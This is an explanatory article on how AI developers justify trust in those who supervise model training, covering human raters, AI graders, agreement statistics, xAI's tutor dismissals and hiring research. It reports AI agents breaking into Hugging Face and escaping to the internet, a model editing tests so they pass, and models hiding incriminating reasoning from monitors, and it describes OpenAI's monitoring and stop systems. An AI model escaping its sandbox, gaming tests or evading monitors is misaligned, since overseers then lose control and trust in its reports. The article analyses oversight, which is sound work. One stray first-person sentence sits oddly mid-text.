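# How AI developers justify trust in those who supervise model training

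## Who supervises the training of an AI model, and what would justify trusting them?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, rather than programming their behaviour line by line. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, so that its outputs come closer to a target set by people and other AI systems. A training supervisor is any person or AI system whose judgement steers, checks, approves or stops this process. This includes a contractor who picks the better of two answers to a medical question, an engineer who designs the scoring, a model that grades another model's code, and a board committee that oversees the whole programme.

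Supervisors' errors carry over into the product. For example, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training from human judgements, says that people tend to favour long answers and answers that agree with them, and that a model trained on their choices can learn to give such answers. Outsiders have little way to judge how good the supervisors are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their leading models as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers.

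The question became more pressing in 2026, as AI took over much of the work that supervisors are supposed to check and models caused incidents before any public release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July. It paused again for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet in September (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the decision (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

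### The stages of training and the people who can intervene

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous collection of text and code and learns to predict what comes next. Nobody scores individual answers at this stage. Staff guide the training by choosing the data and settings, and engineers check the run's measurements. The company's leadership approves the start because the run uses a large share of the company's computers. Anthropic's leadership made this kind of decision when Amodei moved the start of pretraining from November to January. WPXI reported that he said he would extend the delay if safety progress fell short.

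Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In the next stage, fine-tuning, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The writers influence the model's behavior, and so do the staff who draft their instructions and accept or reject their answers.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the classic version, a rater (a person who scores, ranks or corrects outputs for use in training) compares two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences and can score far more answers than people could read. In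 mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer directly. Elsewhere, developers may use an AI grader, a model that scores another model's outputs by following written instructions. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from AI.

The engineers who design the reward often supervise the raters mainly through a contract and an instruction manual. A data vendor recruits the raters, agrees on long written instructions with the developer, and delivers batches of data every week. In Lambert's example, a small contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert calls this data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data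 and an account of how its developers collected it.

During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools for hours, so developers need some way to stop it. OpenAI introduced Control Room for this purpose in November 2026. To start a job, a researcher must link it to an approved safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe in its setting. Control Room gives the job an identification number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that output ends at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. This excludes the time taken to notice the problem. Problems are often noticed by a monitor, a system that reads what another model does and raises an alert. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor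 that follows OpenAI's frontier training runs is itself a model and can order the stop. OpenAI credits this monitor with catching the September incident.

The people who approve a model's move from one stage to the next work at a level above individual training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. It says that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, which leaves open how often either does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the advisory group only makes recommendations under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, and management decides. Managers who want a model finished therefore also judge whether it is safe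 to finish, a conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues regard as built into self-assessment.

### Competence, procedure, accountability and assurance

If a developer announces that expert staff review every change to training, a sceptic could accept part of that statement and doubt the rest.

Competence is the ability to tell a good change from a bad one in the task at hand. A competent reviewer may still work under a poor procedure, with five minutes to review each change and a launch that depends on the decision. Staff can also follow a good procedure without being competent. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether management processes exist, which does not show whether the staff who follow them understand the work.

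Accountability means that an identifiable person is responsible for a decision, has to explain it, and faces consequences if it was wrong. Bodkin and colleagues would hold whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results accountable, however much of the work AI performed. Something like this rule seems unavoidable, because nobody can fire or sue an AI grader, even if it judges code better than any engineer. Responsibility for its scores has to rest with the people who use it. Consequences can also come from outside the company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state attorney general's charge that the company puts growth ahead of "safety and accountability".

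Supervisors at a company with able staff, a good procedure and clear responsibility would deserve trust, but outsiders who cannot confirm these things would have no good reason to trust them. Outsiders need assurance, which is evidence-backed confidence that a claim is true, provided by someone other than the people who did the work. Brundage and colleagues divide assurance into verification, which confirms a specific claim, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that may involve both.

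### What different kinds of evidence rest on

Developers and their critics offer very different things as grounds for trust. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rests on | The most it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | The company's honesty and its knowledge of itself | What the company claims, in a form that others can later hold against it |
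| A credential (degree, licence or certificate) | An examination by some other body, usually on general knowledge | That the person once knew the field |
| Years of service | An employer's decision to keep the person in the job | That the person knows the work and has made no error that anyone noticed and acted on |
| A test of the task | Sample cases with known right answers | That the person or system judges similar cases well under test conditions |
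| A record of results | Past decisions, and later discovery of which were wrong | Good judgement in real work, so far as errors come to light |
| An independent check | An outsider with access and no stake in the answer | That the other evidence is true and covers what matters |

How to rank credentials against years of service is debatable, since years at least concern the actual job, but both are proxies. A time-served criterion grants authority after a set number of hours, years or cases, while a demonstrated-competence criterion grants it once a person or system has passed a test of the task itself. An AI grader has no career history, so the case for trusting it has to begin with tests and records. For staff, Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, an oral exam in which people explain, without AI help, work they are responsible for. At best, the audit could show that someone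 on the team understood the work, but not that the work was safe.

A supervisor's record of results is better evidence than a test only if mistakes are discovered, and in training they may not be. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws that pass from research code into a trained model can go undetected, and that fixing them means training the model again. A supervisor with a clean record may have judged well, or may have made errors that nobody has found.

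An independent check belongs at the bottom of the table only if the checker has enough access to avoid relying on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues argue that company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders are credible but often lack access. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that grade an audit by how little it relies on trusting the company. They place the best current practice at AAL-1 and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Even an independent check can rely in part on the developer's word. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during a pilot review in the summer of 2026. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in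 OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### An invented example: a change to the reward

Suppose a developer is training a coding model by reinforcement learning and scores it by the share of automatic tests its code passes. An engineer discovers that the model sometimes edits the tests so that they pass. She changes the AI grader's instructions so that it takes points off any answer that alters a test, unless the model gives a good reason, since some tests are faulty. A coding assistant writes most of the change. A colleague reads the summary, asks one question and approves it. Over the next week, the grader applies the new rule to two million answers.

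The change looks sensible and resembles guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, which recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). But the exception lets answers that alter a test keep their points if they supply a plausible reason, so training makes plausible reasons more common whether or not the tests were faulty. If the grader accepts a bad excuse in 1% of answers, it gives 20,000 wrong scores, all pushing the model in the same direction. The engineer should expect to find two of these if she reads 200 answers at random, and she has about a 13% chance of finding none.

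Nobody in this story lied or broke a rule. An outsider who wanted to trust the outcome would need to see different things at each step:

- For the engineer's change: the old and new instructions, her reason for the exception, the results of any trial run, and her own account, without AI help, of how a model might exploit the rule.
- For the approval: a dated record with the colleague's name, what the colleague read and for how long, whether refusing would have carried a cost, and how often the colleague has refused before.
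- For the AI grader: its scores on answers that people have already judged with care, including well-disguised tampering, and a random sample from the live run that the outsider draws.
- For the monitoring: every alert and what staff did about it, in logs that nobody inside the company can edit.
- For permission to run at all: the safety case, and proof that someone went back to it when the reward changed.

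The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would supply some of this. They call for people as well as AI agents to review the training data, for write-once storage of what agents do, and for alerts that reach an on-call person and pause the run automatically. They also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the grader, so that training doesn't teach the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines are still the developer's own statements, and an outsider would have to look inside the company to learn whether a given run followed them.

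Until recently, outsiders usually examined only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such a test might catch the coding model making dishonest excuses, but it could not trace them to the engineer's exception or to the approval. That began to change in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for the pilot review, The Straits Times reported. The two worked as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory, ideally with access close to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for further work of this kind. Depending on the assessment, assessors can receive intermediate versions of the model, source code, training data, access to monitoring systems and conversations with the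 staff responsible, ITPro reports. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will examine four things, including whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

That access would cover much of the list above, but the approval remains hard to examine. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. She was quoted by the US public radio network NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that assessors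 may ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, if the engineer and her colleague had debated the exception in a chat, an assessor could find the new instructions in the code but could not read the debate.

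## How do developers show that human raters are fit to judge?

To check the AI grader in the example above, an outsider would compare its scores with careful human judgments of the same answers. Someone then has to check the people who made those judgments, as well as the raters whose choices train a reward model. Developers mostly do this by measuring whether a rater's labels agree with those of the company's researchers, those of other raters, or the labels the same rater gave the same items a week earlier. Agreement is easy to measure and quickly exposes careless raters, but it is much weaker evidence that a rater is right.

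### Choosing, checking and removing raters

Selection usually starts with a screening task. Researchers and candidates label the same small set of items, and the developer keeps the candidates whose labels match the researchers' often enough. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, describes measuring agreement between raters on the same example, which shows consistency, and agreement with experts, which developers use to choose whom to keep. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a research project on AI-written reports, the 16 raters had to match at least 80% of a set of reference labels and then pass a debrief with the lead annotator before starting work. The debrief is a sensible addition because a candidate can pick the better report for a bad reason.

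A longer test makes it less likely that an unqualified rater will pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a candidate's long-run accuracy is 70%. She has about a 24% chance of passing a 20-question test and about a 2% chance of passing a 100-question test. But long tests are expensive because somebody has to prepare a trustworthy answer to every question.

Developers can keep testing raters after the work begins. They can mix hidden questions with known answers into a rater's normal batches, so that she cannot try harder only when she is being tested. They can also repeat an item some weeks later, perhaps with the two answers in reverse order, to see whether she chooses the same one. Wrong answers to hidden questions suggest carelessness or a misread instruction. Inconsistent choices on repeated items suggest that she is guessing or that the two answers are too close in quality to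 rank. Both checks stop working if raters learn to recognise the test items.

When two raters disagree, someone has to settle the dispute, a step called adjudication. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) describes a thorough version, used in its own study of research papers. Two people labelled each item independently and discussed their differences, and a third decided the cases they could not resolve. Labelling 41 papers this way cost about €6,300 in staff time. A developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons will more likely take a majority vote or discard the disputed items. Discarding them is cheap but removes many of the hard cases from the training data.

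The developer or its vendor retrains or drops raters whose scores fall, and may discard their recent work. The best performers can be promoted. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers selecting raters with high agreement as "super raters".

### OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT

InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor. It chose them on four criteria:

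- **Flagging sensitive text.** Researchers labelled prompts and answers that might provoke strong negative feelings, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- **Writing answers.** Candidates replied to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
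- **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

Ouyang and colleagues chose raters using soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. One criterion was subjective, so the final choice was too. The chosen raters then went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers kept revising the written instructions as they found confusing or inconsistent points.

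During the actual work, the screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired a second, unscreened group from the same vendors to see whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the model too. The unscreened raters agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points).

The agreement rate is no evidence that the screening worked, but it doesn't show that the screening was useless either. OpenAI was selecting for skill with sensitive material, and people who notice more in a text may well disagree more about it. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If that figure carries over to InstructGPT's broader tasks, some of the researchers would have struggled to meet their own 75% cut-off.

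### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

All of these percentages are raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two people who label at random will also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance.

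Suppose two raters mark 200 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The first accepts 75% of them and the second accepts 70%. If they decided at random in those proportions, both would accept 52.5% of the answers (0.75 × 0.70) and both would reject 7.5% (0.25 × 0.30), so chance alone would give 60% agreement. They actually agree on 160 answers, or 80%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

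With these totals, both raters accepted 125 answers, both rejected 35, and they split on 40. They therefore agreed on fewer than half of the 75 answers that at least one of them rejected. If the rejected answers are the dangerous ones, the 80% agreement rate overstates how well the raters agree on the answers that matter most.

Raw agreement between raters is even more misleading when a label is rare. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of answers as harmful will agree about 90% of the time, because both usually flag nothing, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero.

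Raw agreement between raters can look much higher than kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers use human evaluation, reports 81% raw agreement on yes-or-no questions and 69% on questions with several options. The kappas were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.52, because chance produces fewer matches when there are more options. These figures are rough because they come from only five papers.

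| Who judged what | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: screened raters, model answers | 72.6% | About 0.45, if chance gives 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: unscreened raters, model answers | 77.3% | About 0.55, if chance gives 50% |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues: researchers, details of published papers | 79.2% | 0.59 (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa) |
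| *Illusions of the Gold Standard*: yes-or-no questions about papers | 81% | 0.51 |
| *Illusions of the Gold Standard*: questions with several options | 69% | 0.52 |

The 50% in the first two rows is an assumption. OpenAI's raters could also declare a tie, and that changes what chance would give.

Kappa can also be misleading when a label is very rare, because one or two items can change it a lot. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a negative value for one such category and attributed it to the small number of cases rather than to real disagreement. A developer that wanted outsiders to judge its raters would have to publish the raw agreement, kappa and the number of items under each label.

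### Why agreement does not establish competence

A test against researchers' labels measures how often raters agree with the researchers. If a screening test has 50 answers to medical questions and the researchers have mislabelled five, a doctor who judges every answer correctly will score 90%, while a candidate who shares the researchers' misconceptions will score 100% and is more likely to become a super rater. A developer that hires, keeps and promotes raters for agreeing with its researchers will tend to end up with a team that judges as they do, whether or not they are right.

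The researchers' instructions can also change what counts as a good label. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues openly describe this as a difficult design decision that they left for later. A rater who followed the training instructions perfectly would have preferred some answers that a rater following the evaluation instructions would have marked down. High agreement under either set of instructions shows that raters understood what the company wanted.

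Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make mistakes on the same items, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, even though every measure of agreement is high.

Raters do share errors. Besides the taste for long and flattering answers, Lambert describes a bias in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. The layout of the task can also shift a whole team's judgements at once. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides, reports an experiment that tested five designs of a labelling task. Depending on the design, raters labelled between 52% and 59% of the material as offensive, and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. A developer normally uses one design for everyone, so its agreement figures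 would not reveal such a shift.

In mathematics, coding and some other tasks, a developer can check the answer without asking for anyone's opinion. Even for a poem, a developer can check whether every sentence starts with a required letter. Hidden questions on such tasks measure correctness, so a rater who scores 95% on a few hundred of them has demonstrated real skill.

I think this reply is sound but covers less than it seems to.

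When a program can check answers, developers can use it to produce training data by pairing a right answer with a wrong one, as Lambert describes. They therefore need human raters most for tasks where the raters' competence is hardest to test. Skill at spotting a faulty proof is weak evidence that someone can pick the kinder of two replies to a grieving user. Lambert also notes that the preferred answer in a pair only has to be better than the alternative, so a rater can judge well and still choose an incorrect answer.

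When there is no checkable answer, developers can ask raters for their reasons. In the project on research reports, raters had to state the main factor behind each choice, for example that one report covered more of the requested questions while the other contradicted itself. A reviewer can check such claims even if the overall preference is a matter of judgement. The researchers set no fixed weights for the different qualities of a report because they wanted to capture how people trade them off. Some disagreement between raters reflects real differences in priorities, and removing the dissenters would destroy the information the researchers set out to collect.

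Developers can also test whether one group's preferences hold for another. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The raters therefore mostly shared the same preferences, at least among people from the same two sources. But of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and 44% gave their nationality as Filipino or Bangladeshi. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it acknowledged that its procedure did not guarantee alignment with any broader group's preferences. Screening tests cannot settle whether raters are fit to judge questions of value, because that depends partly on whom the raters represent.

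### What developers disclose now

There is little public information about current raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer might publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though some of that fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 items were new and several others were stricter. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 points each.

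Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 items, three of which concern data that people create for training. These three cover the five largest sources of such data, the instructions the workers received, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. None covers how the developer tested the workers or how often they agreed, so a company could earn full marks on all three without publishing any evidence that its raters judge well. Companies tend to score poorly on the whole group of items about acquiring data. In 2026, Lambert still uses the instructions OpenAI released for InstructGPT as his example of instructions for raters.

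Academic researchers publish more, but they also omit much of what a reader would need. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but described any training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than those that used them to build datasets.

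Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that a practice may exist even when it is not described. This also applies to companies. A developer that spends millions of dollars on human data has good commercial reasons to test the people who produce it, and probably does, but outsiders have no results to examine.

### From general raters to domain experts

As models improve, general raters can assess less of what they read. Someone without training in chemistry can tell whether an explanation of a reaction is clear, but will prefer a wrong explanation if it is clearer than the right one. Developers have therefore looked for specialists. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies expert raters, assigns each rater topics in her own field. She writes a prompt, ranks the model's answers and explains the ranking in detail. Lambert reports that developers have to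 book mathematical reasoning and coding work weeks in advance. He adds that much of the human work is now writing prompts and doing tasks at the limit of what models can do.

This change undermines the usual screening test. OpenAI's researchers could write the reference labels for InstructGPT because the tasks required general judgement. A researcher who is not a chemist cannot write them for chemistry, so the developer needs other chemists to prepare the test and settle disputes. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so it is harder to afford having several judge the same item. Relying on degrees and experience is cheaper, but how well those predict performance is a separate question.

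### xAI's tests and dismissals in September 2025

xAI made the change abruptly. Its largest team consisted of about 1,500 people, known as tutors, who rated and labelled material to train the company's chatbot, Grok. Some were specialists, while generalists moved between projects such as reviewing video, audio and long pieces of writing. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reconstructs the events from workers' accounts and internal records. xAI did not respond to its request for comment.

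From 5 September, the team lost several senior people, including its manager. Some workers then had to explain in one-to-one meetings what they did at the company. Diego Pasini, the team's new head, told workers to take tests that would determine their future roles. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, he made the request on a Thursday. Workers had less than 24 hours to complete the tests. Two told Business Insider they had stayed up through the night, and another ran out of time.

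The tests covered science, mathematics, coding, safety, Grok's personality and a category named "Shitposters and Doomscrollers". For the last of these, workers ranked posts on X, Musk's social network, from "Weak" to "Banger", identified spam, shared their favourite memes and supplied a screenshot of their own activity on the site. Former workers said they also had to rate memes with explicit images, one of which showed a sexual assault. In a simpler audio test, workers had to tell an AI-generated voice from a human one.

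xAI began dismissing workers on the night of Friday 12 September, the day the tests were due. It emailed them to say that it was cutting its team of general tutors, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which relayed a Business Insider report. At least 500 people lost their jobs, about a third of the team. Many lost access to the company's Slack within half an hour, and some learned of their dismissal that way. The company told US workers it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, whichever came first.

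xAI presented the cuts as a change of strategy. It planned to employ fewer generalists and more tutors with deep experience in fields such as coding, finance and medicine, as The Information summarised it, and said that it would expand its specialist team tenfold. The advertised pay for new roles ranged from $45 to $100 an hour, up from $35 to $65. Not all of the specialisms were academic, since the openings included "Memes and Headline Commentary".

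On Monday 15 September, Pasini told a staff meeting that the cuts were over and that tutors would get a 10% raise. A few hours later, workers said, xAI dismissed more than 100 others. Many of them appeared to be on international contracts through outside agencies.

It is unknown whether people who scored higher on the tests went on to judge Grok's answers better. Business Insider does not report the pass marks or who wrote the questions and answer keys. The audio test had a right answer, but the ranking of posts could only measure how closely a worker's taste matched that of whoever set the key. Such agreement may be reasonable to want in a tutor for memes. A deadline of less than a day also favoured people who happened to be free that night.

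The scores may not have decided who stayed. The first dismissals came on the day the tests were due, which left little time for marking, and xAI described the people it was cutting as generalists rather than low scorers. Agency workers seem to have been concentrated in the second round, which suggests that the type of contract may also have mattered. xAI could have checked the tests by comparing scores with the quality of the labels that the same 1,500 people had produced before September, but Business Insider mentions no such comparison.

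## Do credentials and years of service predict good judgement?

In most jobs, years of experience barely help an employer predict how well someone will perform. A test of job knowledge helps considerably more. The evidence comes from decades of research on hiring and on doctors. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of people who supervise AI training, so applying the results to them requires some argument.

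### The case for each criterion

A data vendor can confirm a credential such as a chemist's doctorate in minutes. The university that awarded it has also examined the candidate over several years, far longer than a vendor could. Licence holders have something to lose by careless work, because the issuing body can revoke a licence, whereas universities hardly ever revoke a degree for that reason.

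One reason to require years of service is that people who serve longer are more likely to encounter rare events. If one training run in 1,000 fails in some unusual way and an engineer watches 100 runs a year, she has about a 10% chance of encountering that failure in her first year and a 63% chance within ten years. An examiner who had never heard of the failure could not put it in a test. But the engineer also has to recognise the failure when it happens, and a rule that counts runs does not distinguish careful watching from careless watching.

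A demonstrated-competence criterion relies on a test of the task itself. To find out whether an engineer can review changes to an AI grader's instructions, a developer could give her 20 past changes, some with known flaws, and count how many flaws she finds. Her result is more direct evidence than a degree or a long career, but the test leaves out anything the developer cannot stage, such as whether she would refuse a flawed change when a launch depended on it.

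### What predicts performance at work

Psychologists judge a hiring criterion by its validity, the correlation between people's scores on it and their performance in the job. A validity of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. Suppose an employer compares two random candidates on a criterion with a validity of 0.40. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the candidate with the higher score will be the better worker about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a candidate picked by coin toss.

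In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reworked the existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They concluded that most criteria predict performance less well than psychologists had believed since Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 summary. The estimates below come from their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column applies the bell-curve calculation to the newer estimates.

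| Criterion | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Chance that the higher scorer of two performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same job-related questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (the candidate does part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

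The top-ranked criteria are specific to the job, which supports testing people on the task itself. Still, each is weak enough that an employer who relied on it alone would often choose the wrong person. Results also vary between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation between years of experience and performance is below −0.07 in about a tenth of settings, which means that more experienced people there tend to do slightly worse. Combining criteria helps, and they found a mean validity of 0.47 across all possible combinations of five common criteria, which did not include years of experience.

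Employers who ask for experience usually mean experience gained elsewhere. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) pooled 81 samples of workers. Experience gained before the job had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance (44 samples, 11,785 people), 0.11 with performance in training, and zero with whether people later left. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance to just 0.07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had only just started a new job, though this finding rests on few studies.

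These results and the 0.07 in the table do not independently confirm each other, because Sackett and colleagues reworked existing meta-analyses and probably used many of the same studies.

In a blog post for the LSE, Van Iddekinge and his co-authors suggest that the correlations are low because most measures of experience record how long someone held a job, not how well she did it. The same job title can also involve different work at two companies. This seems especially likely in AI, where a "research engineer" may have spent five years designing rewards or making data load faster.

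"Performance" in these studies often means a manager's rating of someone's ordinary work. A developer needs a training supervisor to do ordinary work well, but also to catch the occasional error that would do serious damage. Someone could get good ratings for years without facing such an error, so the studies don't show whether experience helps people catch one.

### Why selection effects limit these studies

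Researchers can measure job performance only for people who got the job, and this distorts the correlations. Suppose a laboratory hires only engineers with at least five years of experience. Its staff will differ less in experience than its applicants did, so experience will explain less of the difference in their performance. Statisticians call this range restriction. The standard correction is:

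corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among staff, and U is the spread of the hiring criterion among applicants divided by its spread among staff. If hiring had halved the spread of experience, U would be 2. A correlation of 0.07 among staff would then correspond to 0.14 among applicants, so years of experience would still not be a good predictor.

Researchers dispute the size of the correction. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whose employers had almost never used the test to hire them. Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring would have narrowed the range of scores only a little in such studies, yet earlier researchers applied large corrections taken from studies of job applicants. Critics objected to leaving the figures uncorrected. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour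 correction when the necessary information exists, and that leaving it out usually understates validity only modestly. The dispute matters more for the criteria at the top of the table than for years of experience, which came near the bottom even in 1998, when the corrections were generous.

Hiring can also hide the value of experience in a way this formula does not correct. A laboratory that hires someone with one year of experience usually has another reason to do so, such as an outstanding project, while it may hire someone with ten years on experience alone. The less experienced staff will then be unusually talented, so comparing staff within the laboratory will make experience look less useful than it is.

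Dismissals have the opposite effect. If a company dismisses its weakest people each year, its longest-serving staff will be better than average even if nobody has learned anything. This may partly explain why, as Van Iddekinge and his co-authors note, older studies found a moderate relationship between performance and time in the current job.

### Doctors' years in practice

Medicine allows a stricter test of experience, because researchers can compare doctors' decisions with clinical guidelines and count deaths. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected studies published between 1966 and mid-2004 that related doctors' years in practice, or their age, to their knowledge or quality of care. In 32 of the 62 sets of results, more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on others. More experienced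 doctors did better on every outcome in only one set.

The pattern was clearest for knowledge, where all 12 studies found that older or longer-serving doctors knew less. It was weaker for patients' health, with four of seven studies finding at least some worse results with experience and three finding no effect. The strongest study covered 39,007 heart-attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated. That estimate has a standard error of 0.27%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

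Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their methods during training and may not update them regularly. But almost all of this evidence compares older with younger doctors at one point in time, so it cannot show whether doctors get worse over their careers or whether medical schools taught the older ones less about evidence. Judging doctors by whether they follow guidelines also favours recent graduates, who learned the current guidelines as students. Choudhry and colleagues accept that longer-serving doctors may have better judgement in complex cases, which nobody had rigorously assessed.

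Later research has not confirmed a general decline. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) began where Choudhry and colleagues' review ended and covered 63 evaluations published up to November 2020. Of these, 43% linked experience to better care on at least some measures, 35% found no association and 22% linked it to worse care. The benefit was clearest for patient safety, particularly in surgery. In *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies and found that older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, though not consistently for deaths linked to the operation itself. In non-surgical care, the limited evidence favoured younger doctors. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues rated all 17 studies as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

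These results may mean that experience helps when people practise a stable skill and soon see their mistakes. A surgeon repeats similar operations and often learns of complications within days, while a general physician has to keep replacing what she knows and may never hear what happened to a patient she misdiagnosed. This is only a plausible guess, because none of the reviews tested it directly. Supervising AI training looks more like the physician's position.

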